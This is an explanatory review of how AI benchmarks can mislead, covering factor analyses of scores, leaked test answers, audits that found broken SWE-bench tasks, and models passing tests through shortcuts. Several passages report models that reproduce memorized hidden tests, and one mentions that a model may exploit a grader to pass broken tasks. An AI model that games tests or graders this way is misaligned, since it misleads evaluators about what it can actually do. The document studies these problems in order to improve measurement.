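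In this version, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One was strongest on simple counting and parsing. Another covered logical deduction, but also sarcasm and judgments about causes. The third covered tracking changes over many steps, such as following objects as people swap them. If Kearns is right, a single "reasoning" score mixes at least two abilities that improve at different model sizes.

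The dominant factor seems to have disappeared mostly because the scores were transformed, although Kearns credits the inclusion of size. In the thesis, a version with the transformed scores and no size term also had three main factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size did improve the balance between fit and simplicity on standard measures, so it may still belong in the model.

Kearns then tested how well the structured capabilities model predicts scores on each of the 19 subtasks. The test estimated abilities from the other 18 subtasks, fitted the relationship between those abilities and the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask, and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model, 3.561 for size alone, and 1.473 for a method by Ruan and colleagues that treats all variation in scores as ability and none as error.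 Kearns's model did better than Ruan's method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.64), and a single subtask accounts for about 70% of the gap between their average errors. The result is good evidence that other test scores predict a new score much better than size does, but weak evidence for Kearns's way of extracting abilities over Ruan's.

### When tests of validity disagree

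Kearns's data come from a leaderboard that closed in March 2025, and companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead, with a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Zhu's question was about "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with tools. Do they measure anything that ordinary academic tests miss? The main analysis used 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. (The same model at two effort settings counts as two configurations.)

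Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks in advance and used two kinds of test. In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own after Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores. The twelve benchmarks supported only one factor under the rule Zhu had chosen, which keeps a factor only if it is stronger than factors in random data of the same size.

The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a set of three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but larger than chance would produce, and it held individually for three of the four economic benchmarks. This suggested that a single number leaves out some relevant information, even though the structural test supported a single ability.

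The two results are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly strong to stand out from random data, while even a slight improvement in prediction can show up clearly.

The predictive result reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the four economic ones. They therefore show that the whole set contains more information than a single number can express, but not that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. To show that, Zhu would have had to leave out all four economic benchmarks at once or compare their scores with outside results, such as performance in paid work.

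The disagreement matters because someone promoting a new benchmark can choose which test to report. The group with the 500 puzzles could correctly say that its scores contain information an overall index misses, even if it hasn't shown that reasoning is a separate ability. Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run and publish both tests. A benchmark that passes both has a good claim to measure something new. One that passes only the predictive test adds some detail to what an overall index shows, and one that passes neither mostly repeats the results of existing benchmarks.

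Newer models also tended to score higher on the main factor, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on it. A buyer who compares a new model with one from a year earlier will therefore find the newer one ahead on most tests, whatever ability the tests name. Comparing models released at about the same time is a better way to learn whether one is better at reasoning in particular. A plain average explains a high share of the differences in scores, which supports using combined scales, such as the one Epoch AI researchers have built from many benchmarks, as long as nobody uses them to judge a specific ability.

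### Publishing the answers to each item

Total scores can't show why two benchmarks agree. Companies and researchers run such tests all the time but usually publish only the totals, so Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end AI chips to collect their data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that anyone who reports a score should also release the items, the test conditions, and each of the model's answers with its mark. The researchers who proposed this also built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

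The researchers' best example is bAbI Task 15, a benchmark of deduction. A model reads statements such as "Wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf," and has to say what Emily is afraid of. If the items measured only deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal was the answer. But when the researchers grouped items by which models tended to get them right, the groups closely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Some models apparently did better when the answer was an animal they tended to name anyway, a difference the total score doesn't show. This tendency may arise because wolves are more commonly feared than sheep.

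Results on individual questions also help testers find faulty ones. Testers can correlate success on one question with the score on all the others. For a good question, the correlation is clearly positive, because stronger models answer correctly more often. In a sample from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the correlation was 0.84 for one question and near zero or negative for others. A negative correlation may mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, so someone should read the question. The group could screen its 500 puzzles this way before publishing any scores.

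One objection is that published items can more easily end up in training data. The researchers reply that openness also helps developers filter the items out and helps outsiders check whether they did, and that testers can withhold some items or delay publishing them. Another objection is that publishing takes extra work. The answers already exist once a test has been run, so most of the work is converting and checking files, although someone has to pay to maintain a shared archive.

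A table of right and wrong answers, without the wording of the questions, would reduce the risk of leaks. Researchers could still use it to compare two models item by item, repeat the factor analyses and flag suspicious items. But it would not have exposed the problem with the deduction benchmark, because the researchers had to see that the answers were "sheep" and "wolf."

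## Leaked answers and faulty questions

A model can pass a test item because the answer was in its training data, or fail one because the item is faulty. Benchmarks built from public software projects have had both problems at once. In 2026, OpenAI abandoned two such benchmarks within five months.

### How test material gets into training data

A web crawler that collects training text may copy a benchmark's files or forum discussions of its questions. Software benchmarks are especially exposed to such leaks. For example, SWE-bench takes its bug reports and repairs from open-source projects whose code many AI developers use for training, so a model may have seen a repair before anyone turned it into a test.

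Rephrased questions can also leak answers, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) notes that they often get past filters that look for matching text. It also describes leaks that don't involve training, in which an agent with web access finds the questions and answers during the test.

Developers can also train on close imitations of the items. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a simple method in which a model writes new tasks in the benchmark's style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and developers train on the reasoning that worked. The benchmark's makers believe this happened, by accident or on purpose, with two earlier ARC-AGI tests, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. In one case, a model received grids of plain numbers and a prompt that never mentioned ARC-AGI, yet its reasoning used the benchmark's own mapping of numbers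 to colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC-AGI material, though not necessarily on the hidden test items. Training on imitations is harder to judge than a leaked answer because it may teach real skill along with tricks that only work on the test.

### Searching for leaks

The simplest check for leaked answers is a search for text overlap, in which a developer breaks each benchmark item into short runs of words and looks for them in the training data. Outsiders usually can't do this, because companies rarely release their training data. *IronLLM* (2026), a developer's report on small models for robots, combined an overlap search with a search for passages of similar meaning. On most benchmarks, leaving out the matched items changed the score by no more than 2.5 points. This is reassuring only if the searches found most of the leaked items. A match can also be a false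 alarm, and *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats matches only as leads that a person must confirm.

Marker strings, often called canary strings, make benchmark files easier to find in training data. The publisher puts a unique run of random characters in every file, so developers can drop any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has almost certainly trained on one of the files. The method fails when someone copies the questions to another page without the string, or when a developer doesn't filter for it.

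Testers without access to a model's training data can look for signs of memorization by hiding part of a test item, such as an answer option, and asking the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on three leading models, which guessed the hidden parts much less often for newly generated problems than for older benchmarks. They still guessed some hidden parts of the new problems correctly, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that an item leaked.

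*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test that leaves less room for lucky guesses. The researchers gave four public base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out the next test questions in order, with their answers, and even kept the original's misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. The low figures are weaker evidence that a model has not memorized a test than the high figures are that it has, because a model may have memorized items that this prompt did not bring out.

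### How much a leak adds to a score

The same researchers recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four models. But this correction is too severe, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, only 19.9% of the items could still earn credit, and the score fell from 91.21% to 17.21%. The model therefore solved about 86% of the items it had not reproduced and about 92% of those it had. This six-point gap is a better first estimate of the leak's effect than the 74-point fall, although some of the remaining items may have leaked too.

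In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of leaked answers directly by creating the leaks. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with one value to fill in from four options and nothing to show which was right. Singh then trained pairs of model versions, giving each version the right values for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. The versions scored about 25%, the level expected by chance, on tasks whose answers they hadn't been given, and between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks whose answers they had, depending on the model and the programming language.

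Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, and restructuring the data or functions they referred to still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. So paraphrasing a test may not remove the effect of a leak. The sizes of these gains don't apply to ordinary benchmarks, where a model can often solve an item without having seen the answer.

### Fresh tests

Another approach is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched them to the originals by number of steps and size of answer. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. People also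 solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was probably no harder.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had some ability to solve such problems, though less than its GSM8K score suggested.

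Leaks probably don't fully explain the drops in score. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop was relatively unlikely to generate the text. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, yet their scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

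A successor, *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), automates the writing of new questions. A language model turns each problem into a template, a generator of valid values and a program that computes the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a problem about *n* apples and *k* given away. The program must reproduce the original answer before it is used on new values. Sixteen models, most of them leading models from 2025, answered each problem five times.

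| Benchmark | Difficulty and circulation | Original problems | Fresh variants | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy, widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, less widely used | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | Hard, widely circulated | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, in circulation a year longer | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Familiarity with the older problems explains the drop in scores better than the rewriting making problems harder. If the rewriting had made them harder, scores on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too. AIME problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so new numbers might hurt scores more there than elsewhere, but that would not explain why scores fell twice as far on the 2024 exam as on the 2025 one. Each exam has only 30 problems, though, and the published error margins reflect differences between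 models, not chance in which problems were on the exam. The models still solved 70% of the fresh AIME 2024 variants, so most of the measured ability carried over to them.

New tests of software skills are harder to match to the originals in difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on 89 programming tasks after testers changed the requirements or the starting code. Communications of the ACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* notes that models do far worse on SWE-bench-Live, a newer collection of tasks, than on the original, and takes this as a sign of possible contamination. Neither comparison has a control like Beyond-AIME, so the newer or altered tasks may also be harder.

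### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. In 2024, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). That rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a model struggled with. But even if all the other tasks are sound, 16.4% of the benchmark is seriously flawed.

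In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One of these tasks came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The bug report was a request for class diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the report. An engineer who solved the problem with a function of any other name would have failed, because the tests would have crashed on loading.

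In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One SymPy task described a single bug in a function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

Leaked answers can help a model pass faulty tasks like these. One task from Django, a Python framework for building websites, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 reasoned that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, according to its release notes. The model passed, and this was one of 31 tasks it solved that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

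OpenAI then tested models from three companies for memorized material: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the repair and the tests, and let it try for up to 15 turns to get the target model to recite them. A second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Gemini recited an item from its identification number. Claude named the file and method that a repair to an astronomy library had changed, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.

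The example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing. Its prompt included part of a Django bug report about a login function that queried the database even when there was no username. The model produced the actual fix, which returns early if the username or password is missing, but a competent programmer could have guessed most of it.

The audit shows that all three models had trained on some of the benchmark's material. It does not give the number of tasks affected or how many points the leaks added.

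### SWE-Bench Pro and a retracted recommendation

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's tests for memorized answers had found fewer and less serious leaks in that benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code investigated them, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter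 had passed.

### Passes on tasks judged broken

OpenAI's figures also allow a calculation that its audit does not report. A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes. The reviews left either 531 or 482 tasks that nobody had judged broken. Even if the model passed all of those,

587 − 531 = 56

587 − 482 = 105

so at least 56 to 105 of its passes were on tasks judged broken. These are minimums. If the model passed only 90% of the 531 tasks, about 109 of its passes fell on the 200 broken ones.

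There are several ways to pass a broken task:

- The tests may be too weak to catch an incomplete repair.
- The model may guess an unstated requirement, for example by following the naming habits of nearby code.
- It may remember the repair or the tests from training.
- It may exploit the grader, which is a separate problem from leaks.
- The reviewers may have been wrong, and the task was fair after all.

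Weak tests alone probably can't explain all these passes. The agents identified weak tests as the problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), and the engineers identified them as the most common issue in 9.4% (about 69). That leaves at least 26 passes unexplained by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers', unless many tasks with another main fault also had weak tests.

The same subtraction works for SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, which means it passed 475 of the 500 tasks, but only 418 tasks were outside the flawed 82. It therefore passed at least 57 tasks that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. The model may have passed some of these by skillfully guessing what a project's maintainers would want, but memorization is an obvious possible explanation.

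*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found more direct evidence that a different model remembered tests, this time on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro showed signs of knowing rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for the older Kimi K3. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the exact range of notes that the tests allowed for each voice. A musician might guess these ranges without seeing the tests, but guessing is a less likely explanation for an earlier finding by Schaeffer and Räuker. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule.

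Strict tests can lower a score by more or less than leaks and weak tests raise it, depending on the benchmark and the model. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an automated audit found problems in over a quarter of SWE-bench Verified's tasks, and removing those tasks raised agents' average score by 9.9%.

Removing faulty tasks from a benchmark doesn't stop wrong repairs from passing the tests on the remaining tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, cites an audit of the top 30 SWE-bench agents in which about one in five accepted repairs was wrong. At that rate, an agent that scored 80% would have correctly repaired about 64% of the tasks. The review also treats the gap between Claude Fable 5's scores on SWE-bench Verified (95.0%) and SWE-bench Pro (80.0%) as a measure of inflation. But Pro's tasks are meant to be harder, so a gap would be likely even without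 leaks.

### Audit trails and their costs

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that publishers include an audit trail with every leaderboard. They would report how people reviewed the tasks and what those people removed, which unstated details the tests require, what was done to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report separate scores for that part and the rest.

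Companies already disclose some of this, but not in a form that readers can use. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI included a note about evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro when it launched GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic said when it launched Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Both companies still reported their scores on these benchmarks.

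Ganhotra wants companies' private benchmarks to meet the same standard. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE but didn't say what was in the test. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them unless the company lets an auditor examine them.

The largest cost of reviewing tasks is skilled labour. Software engineers did more than 7,000 reviews for two benchmarks: three of each of 1,699 tasks, six of each of 138 and five of each of 286. OpenAI abandoned one of the benchmarks after 18 months and the other after five months.

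AI agents can do much of this work more cheaply. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which two AI models checked 2,265 tasks. When they suspected that a test was too strict, an agent had to write a different repair that followed the task description. The test was counted as too strict only if it rejected that repair, though the models still had to judge whether the repair was reasonable. Fixing tasks was harder than finding fault with them. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded in adding a missing requirement without giving away the solution.

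A second score on the cleaner tasks is slightly less precise. With 482 tasks instead of 731, the standard error of a score of 80% rises from about 1.5 percentage points to 1.8. Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a published list of unstated requirements could itself leak. A list that only identified the broken tasks would reveal far less. With that list and a model's result on each task, anyone could count exactly how many broken tasks the model passed. OpenAI did not publish such a list for either benchmark.

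## Correct answers reached by shortcuts

A model can answer a benchmark's questions correctly by using a shortcut, even when the questions are new to it and the answer key is right. A shortcut is a method that relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in the test items but not in other cases the ability should cover, so it fails in those cases.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, even for strangers, which made fraud unlikely. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions without knowing the answers, and Hans nearly always got them wrong. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly leaned forward a little to watch the hoof and straightened slightly when the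 count was right, and that Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten.

Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, was responding to his questioners' unintentional cues. More sums of the usual kind would not have revealed this, because the questioners always knew the answers. Oskar Pfungst had to test the horse with questioners who did not know them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a similar cue in a widely used collection of photographs. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a small tag naming their source. The researchers traced which parts of a picture an image classifier relied on, and found that it used the tag to identify these horses. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it labelled the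 car a horse. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so relying on the tag also raised the test score, and the score did not reveal the problem.

### Why a short exam can work for people

Companies often test models with exams written for people. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumes models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do, which may be false. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner who knows the usual mistakes can therefore rule them out with a few questions, but a model may make mistakes that no person makes and that no examiner thought to test for.

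The paper states this formally. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l the set that language models can have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that, for every f in F_h,

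if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A person who judges every text in S correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. A model has "potemkin understanding" if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S but f ≠ f\*, and each text it misjudges is a potemkin. (The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.)

Suppose people hold only three views of the haiku: that its lines have 5-7-5 syllables, that they have 5-8-5, or that any three-line poem counts. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then enough to identify the people with the correct 5-7-5 view, because only they will say no. But a model might also say no because it rejects every poem that doesn't mention nature, and this one doesn't. That model would pass the test and still wrongly reject a 5-7-5 haiku about a city.

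Exams designed for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes such an exam but its interpretation of the concept differs at all from the correct one. This definition is strict, because a model that misjudges one text in a thousand meets it just as fully as a model with a bizarre idea of what a haiku is. Whether potemkin understanding matters depends on how common it is.

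### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues measured failures in actual models, whereas Block's lookup machine was a thought experiment. They used a correct definition as the keystone and chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

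The models then had to use the concepts by deciding whether something was an example, writing examples that met given conditions, and editing texts so that they became or stopped being examples. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, produced words that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong for concepts it has defined correctly. The published rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing examples and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is double the models' actual error rate, which was about 28%. The researchers doubled it so that a rate of 1 would correspond to guessing, since a model that guesses yes or no is wrong half the time. They did not double the other two rates, so the models got about 40% of those tasks wrong.

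People can also recite definitions they can't apply, and students pass exams that way. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, because some can state it correctly and still misunderstand the concept. This objection weakens the measurement but not the formal argument. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answered it by also requiring a model to classify several examples correctly before they counted it as having passed. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on ten further examples.

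No people were tested on the tasks, so the human potemkin rate is unknown, though it would probably not be zero. Averaged over the seven models, the error rate for writing examples was about 71% in game theory but 16% for psychological biases. One game-theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player can gain without another losing). Someone who understood Pareto optimality could get this wrong on a first attempt.

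Another of their tests compared each model only with itself. A model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, and the researchers then asked the same model, in a separate query, which was which. Nine models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering. In a harder test, models graded answers to questions they had written, including answers with planted errors. But on that test, o3-mini gave the wrong grade about a third of the time.

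### Checking the rule as well as the answer

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for shortcuts by asking models to explain their answers on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles on coloured grids. A solver studies a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is about a simple idea, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

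In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve grid puzzles and state the rule behind each one. The models received the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, sort them and return the second smallest, which gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered.

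With access to programming tools, o3 completed 75.6% of the grids correctly, slightly more than the 73% for people. But for about 27% of its correct grids, o3 stated a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. The models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models solved the grids.

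The human figure of 7% is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were shortcuts, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than 20 percentage points. People also saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers.

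When the models saw pictures too, they often understood the puzzle but failed to draw the answer, so the scores instead understated their grasp of the ideas. o3 completed 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, and Gemini completed 5.8% but stated the rule for 23.5%.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the potemkin idea to 400 older grid puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, classify five pairs of grids, make a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. On the ordinary test, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 84% and 89%. These models and two others each passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

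Much of that drop is to be expected, because a model with an independent 88% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 53% of the time. GPT-5.4's results also varied between runs: it passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Models also often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program, which is more telling than the drop. On 50 new handmade puzzles, models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time, though only the research team had checked that people could solve them.

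Another way to catch a shortcut is to test a model on many inputs that follow the same rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It got 63% of individual grids right, so if its errors had been randomly distributed across grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. It therefore seems to have had a fully working rule for some puzzles and a partial rule for many others.

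The same researchers trained a small model on three examples of each puzzle, and it fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples it fully solved 58%, presumably because fewer wrong rules fit 24 examples than fit three. This would explain why partial rules are so common. In Qwen3.5-27B, they also found that puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar internal activity, even when the grids looked quite different. This suggests that the model represents some general operations and doesn't rely only on surface cues, although the researchers haven't shown that it uses these representations to solve the puzzles.

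### Changing the question

Testers can also look for shortcuts by changing details of a question that shouldn't affect its difficulty. In the best-known attempt, GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 grade-school mathematics problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Scores fell across 25 models, and the researchers concluded that the models were not reasoning logically. In a separate test, they added irrelevant remarks to problems, such as that five of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, and scores fell by up to 65%.

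*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the name-and-number test on 20 of the models. The change in scores was statistically significant for only eight. For five of those eight, it was no longer significant when the researchers changed the prompt format. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder and accounted for half of the remaining cases.

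All the versions came from only 100 original problems, so a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. But the re-evaluation removes most of the support that tests with new names and numbers gave to the general claim that models can't reason. It didn't cover the problems with irrelevant remarks. Errors on those problems are better evidence of a shortcut, because subtracting the five kiwis makes no sense.

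Current models still make this kind of mistake, though less often. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on easy questions and classified their wrong answers. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading what the question said. For example, a model makes this mistake if it recites the usual seven crossings for the riddle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage when the question says the boat can carry all three at once. These errors made up under 1% of all answers, but most of the questions were not altered puzzles, so a test made up entirely of altered puzzles could give a much higher rate.

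### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another group at Apple drew a broader conclusion from puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

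2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models lacked problem-solving methods that generalize to harder cases.

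Alex Lawsen replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the test had caused some of the failures. In one puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river by boat, with rules about who could be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had counted every attempt at it as a failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move, and some wrote that they were stopping because the list was too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models wrote one that worked. Lawsen later said the reply was a joke and contained mistakes, but it was right that some of the river puzzles were impossible.

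The length of the list of moves can't explain all the Tower of Hanoi failures. At ten tokens a move, a solution for eight disks takes about 2,500 tokens, far below the models' limit of 64,000. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) let models solve the puzzle a few moves at a time and found that they still went wrong at around eight disks. But on river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

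Neither side's evidence settles whether the models could reason. A score of zero on an impossible puzzle doesn't measure ability. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many textbooks, so a model that writes one may be remembering it. A model that makes a mistake somewhere in 255 moves may still know the rule, since even a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long list.

### Easy questions asked many times

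Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure how often leading models fail at things that people find easy. One question requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family test the same skill with different details, such as names or pictures. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

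The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would be right on all sixteen of a family's answers, four for each question. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One wrong answer in six gives 5/15, so a question that the model gets right 83% of the time counts for only 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. By this measure, the five best models averaged 86%.

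| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to be right sixteen times. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all sixteen right about 61% of the time. The best models do better than that because their errors are concentrated on a few questions.

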